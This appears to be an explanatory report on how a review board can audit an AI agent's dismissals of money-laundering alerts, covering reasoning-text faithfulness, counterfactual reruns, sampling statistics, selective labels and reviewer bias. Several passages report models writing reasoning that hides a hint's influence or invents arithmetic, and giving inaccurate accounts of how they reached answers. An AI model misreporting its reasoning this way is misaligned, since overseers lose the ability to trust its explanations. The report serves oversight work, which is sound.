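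Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend reasoning text on different grounds. They argue that a text which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short narrative can't include everything that affected an answer. To test this, they generated many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 texts, while two others were below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata, generating more texts made little difference. They also found that part of a hint's influence on the answer could pass through a text that didn't mention the hint.

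This distinction matters to researchers but doesn't help the board much, because the board has only one original text. If that text omits the manager's note, knowing that fifteen others might have included it makes little practical difference.

Barez and colleagues argue against relying on a model's written reasoning. They describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented some of the arithmetic. In other cases, a model makes an error in its written steps and later uses the right figure without noting the correction, so anyone who followed the steps would get a different answer.

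*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contained no artificial hints. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer, in which case the later steps don't explain why it chose that answer.

Barez and colleagues nevertheless want to keep reasoning text for communication and monitoring. They object to treating it as sufficient without separately testing whether it is faithful. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the subject base a central claim on it, although a language model classified the papers.

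The board should treat what the agent wrote as a source of leads, and give an incriminating passage more weight than an innocent one. If the agent wrote that the manager's note settled the matter, the board has a specific influence to investigate. A passage saying that the transfers fitted a nurse's salary wouldn't rule out the note's influence.

The board can check the factual claims in the text without knowing whether the text is faithful. Khatchadourian separates faithfulness from the question of whether the evidence in that run supported what the agent wrote. To answer that question, the reviewer compares the claim about the salary with the amounts in the stored profile. The reviewer also needs to check how the text relates the numbers, because it can quote the right balance and limit but misstate which is larger.

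### Explanations requested afterwards

The board could also ask the agent why it dismissed the alert. Unlike a human analyst, the model normally can't try to remember, because handling the alert didn't change its weights, and the internal activity behind the decision is gone unless someone stored it. If the board supplies the transcript, the model works from the same evidence as the board. Without the transcript or a stored memory of the case, it has nothing specific to work from. Either way, its answer is a new output, which can vary with the wording of the question, with chance and with any update to the model since the decision.

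A model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong, even right after a simple task. In an example from Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The explanation was clear, and the method it described gives the right answer, but it left out part of what the model had done.

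*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that a fluent explanation may be plausible without reflecting what determined the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases, and argues that models' explanations of themselves do. An explanation could pass that test and still be wrong about one dismissal, because it can describe how the model usually behaves without describing what happened in that particular run.

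If the board asks the agent to explain a decision, it should record the question, the answer, the date and the model version, and file them apart from the original transcript. The bank shouldn't be able to defend the decision on new grounds that it got from the agent later, just as an American government agency can't in court. The board can still use the explanation to choose what to test. If the explanation was that the customer's occupation was decisive, the board can rerun the case with a different occupation and see whether the decision changes.

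### How a counterfactual rerun works

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the basic method, in which researchers pair an original input with a changed one and compare the decisions. It also notes that there is no fixed answer key for such tests, because the right explanation depends on how the particular model responds to the change. The board therefore has to test the bank's own agent:

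1. It decides in advance whether the changed input ought to affect the decision. Khatchadourian recommends specifying which decisions should stay the same and which may properly change.
2. It fixes the model version, instructions, settings and tool responses.
3. It copies the case and changes one input wherever it appears. Here, "nurse" becomes "car dealer" in the profile and in any notes.
4. It runs both versions several times with different seeds, because decisions can vary even when nothing has changed. It alternates between the versions in case the supplier's service changes during the day.
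5. It compares how often each version leads to dismissal.

In a hypothetical example, the agent dismisses the alert in nine of ten runs when the customer is a nurse and in three of ten when she is a car dealer.

| Occupation | Dismissed | Not dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 | 1 |
| Car dealer | 3 | 7 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if occupation made no difference. The 12 dismissals would then be scattered at random over the 20 runs. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten runs are the nurse's. In 1,826 of them, the nurse gets nine or more of the dismissals, and in another 1,826 the car dealer does. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 3,652/184,756, which is about 0.02, or one in fifty.

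### What the result supports

The board has fairly good evidence that, for this alert and this version of the system, the stated occupation affects the chance of dismissal. The size of the effect is much less certain. The observed difference is 60 percentage points, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 17 to 81.

The result also doesn't prove that occupation decided the original case. If the true rates were exactly 90% and 30%, then in 100 pairs of runs that differ only in occupation, the system would dismiss the nurse's alert 90 times and the car dealer's 30 times. Changing the occupation would have prevented between 60 and 70 of the 90 dismissals of the nurse's alert, or 67% to 78%. The board can't tell whether the original dismissal was one of these.

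Occupation can be a legitimate consideration, since large cash deposits are more common in some jobs than others. If the bank's procedure required the agent to ignore occupation, the reruns suggest a fault. If the procedure allowed the agent to consider it but the reasoning text never mentioned it, the agent's stated reasons were incomplete.

A negative result wouldn't show that occupation is irrelevant, because ten runs of each version are too few to detect a modest effect reliably. For example, if the agent dismissed nine of ten alerts for the nurse and seven of ten for the car dealer, the *p*-value would be about 0.58.

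### What can go wrong with the comparison

Inputs are often related. The customer's profile may also name a hospital as her employer. If the board changes only the occupation, the agent could still infer from the employer that she is a nurse, and the board might wrongly conclude that her job didn't matter. The risk score may also depend on occupation. Because the board has frozen the tool responses, the score stays at 91, and the test misses any influence that occupation had through the score. To include it, the board would have to recalculate the score for a car dealer. It could also run a second test that changes the occupation, employer and salary together, but this would measure only their combined effect.

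Changing one field can also create an unrealistic customer. The agent may escalate the alert for a car dealer on a hospital's payroll because the profile contradicts itself, not because of the job. The board can help distinguish these explanations by testing a third version that changes "nurse" to "librarian". The profile still looks odd, but librarians are no more associated with large cash payments than nurses are. If the agent escalates the librarian's alert as often as the car dealer's, the contradiction is the more likely cause.

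An odd profile might also lead the model to treat the case as a test. Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this in their models' reasoning and found them in up to 14.1% of one model's texts when the user's message stated the preference outright. They excluded those runs from their main results.

Rerunning one alert many times doesn't tell the board about other alerts. If the board reran each of 20 alerts ten times, it would have 200 runs but only 20 cases. Gema and colleagues also used each scenario many times, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. Treating every run as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

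The *p*-value of 0.02 also assumes the board set out to test occupation. Suppose it had tried ten different inputs and reported the one with the most striking result. If none of them mattered and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, and the occupation result would no longer pass. The board could instead treat the first round as a search, then test occupation alone on a fresh set of runs. In either case, it should report all ten inputs so a court can see how many comparisons the board made.

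## Choosing which decisions to review and estimating error rates

To find out how often the agent made the same mistake with other customers, the board has to review other alerts. Suppose the agent handled 10,000 alerts last year, escalating 1,000 and dismissing 9,000. Nobody will read 9,000 transcripts closely, so the board has to pick some, and how it picks them determines what it can conclude about the rest. Official guidance may not explain how to pick them. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that sampling may be enough human review for repetitive work, such as AI-assisted reading of scanned text, but gives no sample size or method.

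### Four ways to choose cases

| Selection | How the board picks cases | What it learns about all 9,000 dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint-led | It reads decisions that someone has challenged | Only that the faults it found exist |
| Risk-targeted | It reads the decisions most likely to be faulty | Only that the faults it found exist |
| Random | It gives every dismissal the same chance of selection | An estimated fault rate, with a margin of error |
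| Stratified | It divides the dismissals into groups and samples at random within each | An estimated rate for each group and, after weighting, for all of them |

Complaints can expose a fault that nobody inside the organisation was looking for. Regulators investigated Apple Card, for example, after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women, as Cobbe and colleagues note. But the number of complaints depends on who notices a decision and can challenge it. A customer may complain if the bank blocks a payment, but a money launderer will not complain that the agent dismissed an alert about them. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that people report voluntarily. Their guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

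Risk-targeted review finds more faults per hour of reading because it selects the cases that look most likely to be faulty, which also makes its fault rate a misleading estimate of the overall rate. If the board picks the 100 most suspicious dismissals and finds 30 faults, it knows that at least 30 of the 9,000 dismissals (about 0.3%) were faulty, but it can't apply the 30% rate to the others.

A review can also sample at random within a narrow group, but the resulting error rate applies only to that group. In *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) estimated from a random sample of 150 automated decisions on burial benefits that 83% contained an error and 16% left the family underpaid. Most of the errors concerned the cost of transporting the body, and the software processed 90% of the burial allowances correctly.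 The sample covered only eligible claimants with a funeral bill on file, so the 83% can't be used to infer how often the software made errors on burial claims in general.

A random sample of all 9,000 dismissals would support a claim about all of them if the list is complete, since a dismissal missing from the log can't be selected. But a random sample would include few of the rare but important cases. If 500 of the dismissed alerts had risk scores above 80, a sample of 300 would include only about 17 of them.

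Stratified sampling fixes this. The board could take 150 cases from the 500 high-risk dismissals and 150 from the other 8,500. Suppose it finds 15 faults in the high-risk group (10%) and 3 in the other (2%). It then weights each rate by the size of its group:

500 × 0.10 + 8,500 × 0.02 = 50 + 170 = 220 faulty dismissals

That is 2.4% of the 9,000. Without the weights, the board would have reported 18 faults in 300 cases, or 6%, because it deliberately read a larger share of the high-risk alerts than of the others.

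### When a random sample contains no faults

Suppose the board reads 300 random dismissals and finds no faults. If a share *θ* of all dismissals is faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones is (1 − *θ*)³⁰⁰. At a fault rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and at higher rates it is even smaller. The board can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the fault rate.

The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

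A 1% bound still allows up to 90 faulty dismissals among the 9,000. It is also weak evidence against rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 300 random cases is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000 dismissals, the board would need to read about 3,000 cases from a very large log. Here it would need only about 2,550, because the sample is a large part of the 9,000 dismissals, nine of which would have the fault. If the fault only affects a recognisable type of alert, such as those involving a particular currency, the board could find it with much less reading by sampling from that group.

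These estimates assume that the reviewers recognise every fault they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that readers who see "no events" in a drug trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the bank's reviewers catch only 70% of faults, the 1% bound from the 300 clean cases applies only to faults they would have caught, and the bound on all faults rises to 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. If they catch 20%, it rises to 5%. At a 70% catch rate, their chance of spotting the one-in-1,000 fault in a sample of 300 falls from 26% to 19%, and they would need about 4,300 cases to have a 95% chance.

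A reviewer that can't detect a certain kind of fault can't put an upper bound on how often it occurs. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, which would normally suggest a failure rate below about 3%. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, so it could not have reported most of these defects. The conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult cases, so 23 defects per 100 conversations isn't the agent's normal rate.

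### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also flag decisions that were sound. Suppose the bank's reviewers flag 8% of a random sample. When the bank tested them on decisions whose status it already knew, they caught 70% of the faulty ones (their sensitivity) and cleared 96% of the sound ones (their specificity). The flagged share *p* consists of the faults they catch and the sound decisions they wrongly flag:

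*p* = *s* × *θ* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *θ*)

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *θ* the true fault rate. Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1) = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.66 ≈ 6%

We can check this with 1,000 dismissals, 61 of them faulty. The reviewers catch about 42 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag about 38 of the 939 sound ones, so they flag about 80 in total, or 8% of all dismissals. Nearly half the flags are false alarms, even though the reviewers clear 96% of sound decisions, because sound decisions far outnumber faulty ones.

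The correction can go in either direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For the bank's reviewers, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.30), or about 12%. The flagged share is too high if the true rate is below that, and too low if it is above.

The corrected figure looks more precise than it is, because the bank has only estimated its reviewers' error rates. Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

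√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If the board reviewed *n* = 300 cases and the bank tested its reviewers on *m*₀ = 100 sound decisions and *m*₁ = 100 faulty ones, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0% to about 13%, using small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend. That interval is so wide that the board could hardly report its 6% estimate as a finding.

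The middle term contributes most of this uncertainty, because nearly all dismissals are sound and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects every one of them. Testing the reviewers on 1,000 sound decisions would narrow the interval to about 2% to 12%, while testing them on more faulty decisions would barely help.

The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, measures how well the reviewers tell faulty decisions from sound ones. It is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who guess. At 0.66, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 1.5 points, but at 0.1 the shift would be 10 points. The formula can also give a negative rate, such as about −3% if the bank's reviewers had flagged 2% of cases. A small negative result may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the reviewers' error rates have changed since the bank tested them.

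Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that error rates measured in one setting can be misleading in another. When the same AI judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models could confidently rank the worse model above the better one. A bank that tested its reviewers on an old agent's decisions should therefore test them again on the new agent's decisions before it compares the two agents.

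*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same kind of assumption. It applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, after testing the classifier on 164 pairs. The larger set included pairs from two human reviewers, but the test set had none, and the paper acknowledges that the classifier's error rates might be different for such pairs.

### When outcomes are known only for some decisions

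A reviewer can usually tell from a complete record whether the agent followed the procedure, but not whether the customer was laundering money. The bank learns that mainly from investigations, and it mostly investigates alerts that the agent escalates.

Suppose investigators confirm laundering in 200 of the 1,000 escalated alerts. The bank also learns of 10 cases among the 9,000 dismissed alerts, perhaps from the police. The agent appears to have escalated 200 of 210 laundering cases, or 95%, but the true share could be lower because nobody has investigated the other 8,990 dismissals.

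Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decisions under review determine which cases' true outcomes, or *labels*, anyone sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, in which a bank learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict, since nobody learns what a person kept in jail would have done on release.

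A larger log doesn't solve the problem. The bank could try to infer the missing outcomes from escalated alerts that resemble the dismissed ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to get a single estimate this way, and can give only a range without them. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is known doesn't depend on what the outcome is. This fails if an analyst escalated an alert because of a phone call that nobody logged. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of producing a known outcome. This fails if the agent dismissed every alert with a score below 20.

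In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the record contains everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using cases where experts consistently agree. At the bank, if experienced analysts always dismiss a certain type of alert, reviewers could use that agreement in place of the missing outcomes, but this would also preserve any mistake the analysts share.

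*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a strict analyst escalates alerts that a lenient one would dismiss, the strict analyst's investigations show what the lenient one may be missing. This works best if alerts are assigned to analysts at random, but even then it provides no information about alerts that both would dismiss.

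The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of dismissals. Suppose the bank investigates 300 and finds laundering in 6, or 2%. That suggests about 180 missed cases among the 9,000 dismissals, so the agent escalated about 200 of 380 laundering cases, or 53% instead of 95%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six cases, and the true share escalated could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Still, the sample gives the board a defensible estimate, which complaints and police reports could not, however many it received.

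### Estimating what another rule would have achieved

The board may also want to know whether a different rule, such as escalating every alert with a risk score above 80, would have worked better. Rerunning the old alerts would show which ones the new rule would escalate, but not what investigators would have found, because the log contains only the result of the action the agent took.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, faced the same difficulty at Yahoo. They wanted to test new rules for choosing which news article to show on the front page, but the log recorded whether a visitor clicked only on the article that the visitor had seen. They could have built a simulator of visitors' behaviour, but mistakes in the simulator would have distorted the results. Their replay method uses the log itself:

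1. For a time, the website chooses at random among *K* articles, each with the same chance, and records the visitor's details, the article and whether the visitor clicked.
2. The researchers give the new rule each visitor's details and see which article it picks.
3. If it picks the article that the visitor actually saw, they keep the visit and its result. Otherwise, they discard the visit.
4. The share of kept visits with a click estimates how well the new rule would have done.

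Because the articles are chosen at random, every visit has a 1/*K* chance of a match, whatever the visitor is like, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. The method discards the visits that don't match, so with 20 articles, 1,000 usable visits require a log of about 20,000. Li and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased if the log is long enough, and its results agreed well with tests on live visitors.

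A bank can't choose between dismissing and escalating by tossing a coin. Inverse propensity weighting handles logs in which some actions were more likely than others. It gives more weight to results from actions that were unlikely at the time:

estimated result per case = (1/*n*) Σ (*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × *r*ᵢ

For each of *n* logged cases, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the original system would take the action it took, *q*ᵢ is the chance that the new rule would take the same action, and *r*ᵢ is the result. For the bank, *r*ᵢ is 1 if an investigation confirmed laundering and 0 otherwise.

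Suppose the agent had a 10% chance of escalating an alert with a score of 85, and it did escalate it. The new rule would certainly escalate the alert, so its weight is 1/0.1 = 10. The alert represents ten similar ones, nine of which the agent would typically have dismissed. A dismissed alert with the same score gets a weight of zero, because the new rule would never dismiss it.

These are invented figures for all the alerts with scores above 80:

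| Risk score | Alerts | Chance of escalation | Escalated | Laundering confirmed | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–90 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 91–100 | 280 | 50% | 140 | 42 | 2 | 84 |

The board estimated that the new rule would have found 104 laundering cases among these 680 alerts, compared with the agent's 44, and would have required 500 more investigations. Without the weights, the board would have applied the rate among the 180 escalated alerts (44 cases, or 24%) to all 680 and estimated 166 cases. That figure is far too high because the agent mostly escalated the riskier alerts.

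The estimated 20 cases in the top row are based on only two confirmed cases, so one more would have added ten to the total. Less likely actions get larger weights, which make the estimate less stable.

Both methods require knowing how likely the agent was to choose each action. The replay method assumes that every action was equally likely, although Li and colleagues say that it can be adapted to other random choices if more data is discarded. Inverse propensity weighting divides by the probability. If the agent's real chance of escalating the lower-scoring alerts was 5%, not 10%, the weight should have been 20 and the top row should have been 40 cases.

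An agent built on a language model doesn't usually record how likely its final decision was. The board could estimate this by rerunning an alert, but only roughly with ten reruns. It would be better for the bank to set a known probability in advance, by sending a random 2% of the alerts the agent dismisses to an analyst for full investigation and logging that it did so. Each of the roughly 180 investigations would have a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and together they would also provide the random sample needed to estimate how much laundering the agent misses.

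Neither method can evaluate an action that the original agent never took, even with more logs from that agent. If the agent never escalated alerts with scores below 20, the replay method would find no matches among those alerts, and the weighting method would have to divide by zero. Both methods also fail for a new option, such as freezing the account while someone investigates.

Both methods also work better for single decisions than for an agent's whole run. If a new agent had a 50% chance of matching the old one at each of ten steps, only about one run in 1,000 would match at all ten. Both methods rely on future cases resembling the logged ones, and launderers may change their behaviour once the bank changes its rule.

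### An audit of automated death benefits

The Department of Veterans Affairs pays a monthly benefit to families of people who died as a result of military service. Since 2020, software has been able to grant these claims without human involvement. It reads the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, authorises the payment and writes the letter. The software is simpler than an AI agent, but an auditor has to make the same choices about sampling.

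VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) used a stratified sample of grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. Because early checks had suggested that claims involving high blood pressure were riskier, the OIG sampled 80 of the 1,003 such claims and 80 of the other 7,485. The estimates covered 8,119 decisions after allowing for claims outside the review's scope.

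| Finding | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimated total | 90% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 | At least 7,969 |
| Letter omitted findings in the family's favour | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,020 |
| Payment was wrong | 9 | 418 | 124 to 713 |

The inspector published the population, the sample sizes, the method and the margins of error, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The limit in the top row comes from applying the rule of three to proper evidence listings instead of errors. None of the 160 sampled decisions listed its evidence properly, so at most about 3/160, or 1.9%, of all the decisions did.

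The department complained that the inspector hadn't explained how the two groups compared. The published totals imply an answer. Each high-blood-pressure case stood for about 12.4 decisions and each of the others for about 89.1, so the nine payment errors give a total of 418 only if five were in the first group and four in the second:

5 × 12.4 + 4 × 89.1 ≈ 418

Five errors in 80 cases and four in 80 are no evidence of a real difference, and the inspector didn't claim one. The split also explains why the margin of error is so wide, because one more payment error found among the other claims would have added 89 to the estimated total. Taking more of the sample from the larger group would have given a better estimate of the overall rate.

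The best estimate of the payment-error rate is 418 out of 8,119, or about 5%, and the best estimate of improper payments is $6.7 million. The main text of the audit gives lower limits of "at least 2 percent" and at least $2.7 million. The inspector chose these because an estimate based on nine cases is unstable. That is cautious, but a reader who skips the appendix could take 2% as the likely rate and would not see the $6.7 million estimate.

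The audit covers only grants. When the software can't grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff, so the sample can't show how many eligible families the software failed to recognise. The inspector also doesn't estimate how many errors the audit team missed. The department's quality staff agreed with the errors the team identified, which makes false alarms unlikely. But if the team caught only 70% of the payment errors, the total would be about 600 rather than 418.

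The department's own quality reviews had a more basic weakness, because their checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had reached the right outcome but not whether the letter contained everything the law requires. Reviewers could therefore have read every decision without recording that it listed only the death certificate as evidence. An analyst had reported this defect in April 2020, and the department closed the report that month without changing anything.

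An estimated error rate depends as much on what counts as an error as on the sample. In an audit of VA software that decided survivors' benefits claims, nearly all the sampled decisions had some legal or procedural defect, but about 5% involved a wrong payment. The software had granted every claim in the sample, and the inspector found that the evidence supported most of the grants. A radio station's headline about the audit, WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), wrongly suggests that nearly every family lost its benefit.

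None of these rates shows whether staff would have done better. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made errors in about 34% of 27,100 cases involving cuts to disability payments. That review covered different cases and defined errors differently, so its figure can't be compared with the 98% or the 5%. A fair comparison would apply one checklist to death-benefit claims decided by staff and by software. Some defects might be common to both, since officials told the inspector that staff often wrote the same kind of short explanation that the audit counted against the software.

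## How reliably people judge past decisions

Knowing that the customer was laundering money can distort the board's judgement of the dismissal. Psychologists have studied such distortions for half a century, mostly with students, doctors and people watching video. Their results apply only partly to reviews of AI logs.

### Hindsight bias

People who know that something happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 papers discuss it.

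The first experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. The other four groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them got a false ending. Students given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students given no ending.

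Fischhoff repeated this with other stories and groups. Being told an outcome raised the probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the increase was largest for unlikely outcomes. This is a problem for the bank because few alerts turn out to involve laundering, so a confirmed case is an unlikely outcome.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One detail in the passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a board that knows about the laundering may see a warning in a detail of the customer's profile that looked trivial on the day of the decision.

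Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The average shift was still 9.2 points. Another group guessed how students who did not know the ending had answered, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points. A board has much the same task when it asks what a competent analyst would have seen in the alert.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks them, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons.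 The other failure has a similar title and a nearly identical conclusion, so the two may share data. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful repeat of a related experiment, which found an effect of 0.40 in 608 people.

The effect is probably real, but its size varies too much for a board to correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from its sense of how obvious the laundering was.

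In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues on legal rather than experimental grounds that the problem is worse for AI. After a mechanical failure, an expert can trace the accident to a sheared bolt and ask whether a reasonable engineer would have foreseen the bolt failing. When nobody can reconstruct why a model failed, a court may infer negligence from the accident itself. A good transcript would reduce this problem, since it at least shows what information the agent had.

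### Outcome bias

Outcome bias can lead a reviewer to rate a decision as worse because it had a bad result, even when the reviewer accepts that nobody could have predicted that result.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles after learning the outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome could not reveal a fact the decision-maker had overlooked. The first study had only 20 participants, each of whom judged 15 cases.

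Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that study with 692 people, each of whom judged one case. In every case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Depending on the case, he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

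| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision and the odds were the same in every version. Failure lowered ratings of the physician's decision more than ratings of the patient's, so reviewers may judge a failed decision more harshly when it was made on someone else's behalf. Every version included an outcome, so the study can't separate credit for success from blame for failure.

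Most participants thought the outcome ought to count, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people thought it should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher (1.71) than the failed one (0.96). Part of what psychologists call a bias is therefore a principle that people openly hold. If a board's members haven't agreed on whether outcomes count, they may be applying different tests without noticing.

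Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the outcome and hindsight effects are independent. If so, a board that correctly worked out how uncertain the alert looked at the time could still rate the agent's decision lower because the laundering happened.

### Doctors judging the same case

The closest parallel to a review board is in Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*. They sent 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, descriptions of four patients and the care each had received. At random, a doctor learned that the patient did well, learned that the patient did badly, or learned nothing about the result. These are the shares who rated the care as adequate:

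| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache that had received excellent care, the outcome made no difference to the doctors' judgments. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who learned of a bad outcome estimated that its chance had been 32%, compared with 15% among those who weren't told the outcome. Years of experience did not reduce this effect.

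Knowing that a case ended well can also mislead reviewers. The chest-pain patient had received poor care, yet three times as many doctors accepted that care when they were told the patient recovered as when they weren't told the outcome. If the bank reviews only dismissals that ended badly, it will judge them too harshly. It may also be too lenient with a careless dismissal if it knows the customer was innocent.

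The doctors read short descriptions and knew that their answers would have no consequences. A real board has more to read and more time to argue, but its members are also professionals judging a colleague's or a system's work from a written account.

The table also shows how much doctors can disagree about the same account. Among doctors who were not told the outcome, 31% accepted the care of the injured patient and 69% did not. The chance that two of them picked at random would agree was 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, not much better than tossing a coin. Among doctors told of a bad outcome, 9% accepted the care and 91% did not, which raised the chance of agreement to 0.09² + 0.91², or 84%. These doctors knew nothing more about the care itself, but knowing the outcome moved them towards the same answer. High agreement among reviewers about a notorious failure is therefore weak evidence that they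 are right.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement can also be high by chance. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 dismissals. They agree that 80 were justified and 6 were not, and the other 14 split evenly:

| | B: justified | B: unjustified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: justified | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A: unjustified | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 86% of cases. But each called 87 dismissals justified, so even if they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would often have matched. The expected agreement is:

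0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 77.4%

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually filled:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value here is low, and when A calls a dismissal unjustified, B agrees only 6 times in 13. A customer or employee facing consequences from A's verdict would have about an even chance of getting a different verdict from B.

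Now suppose B stops reading the cases and calls every one justified. Agreement rises to 87%, because A called 87 cases justified, but kappa falls to zero. A manager who tracked only the percentage would think the reviews had improved slightly.

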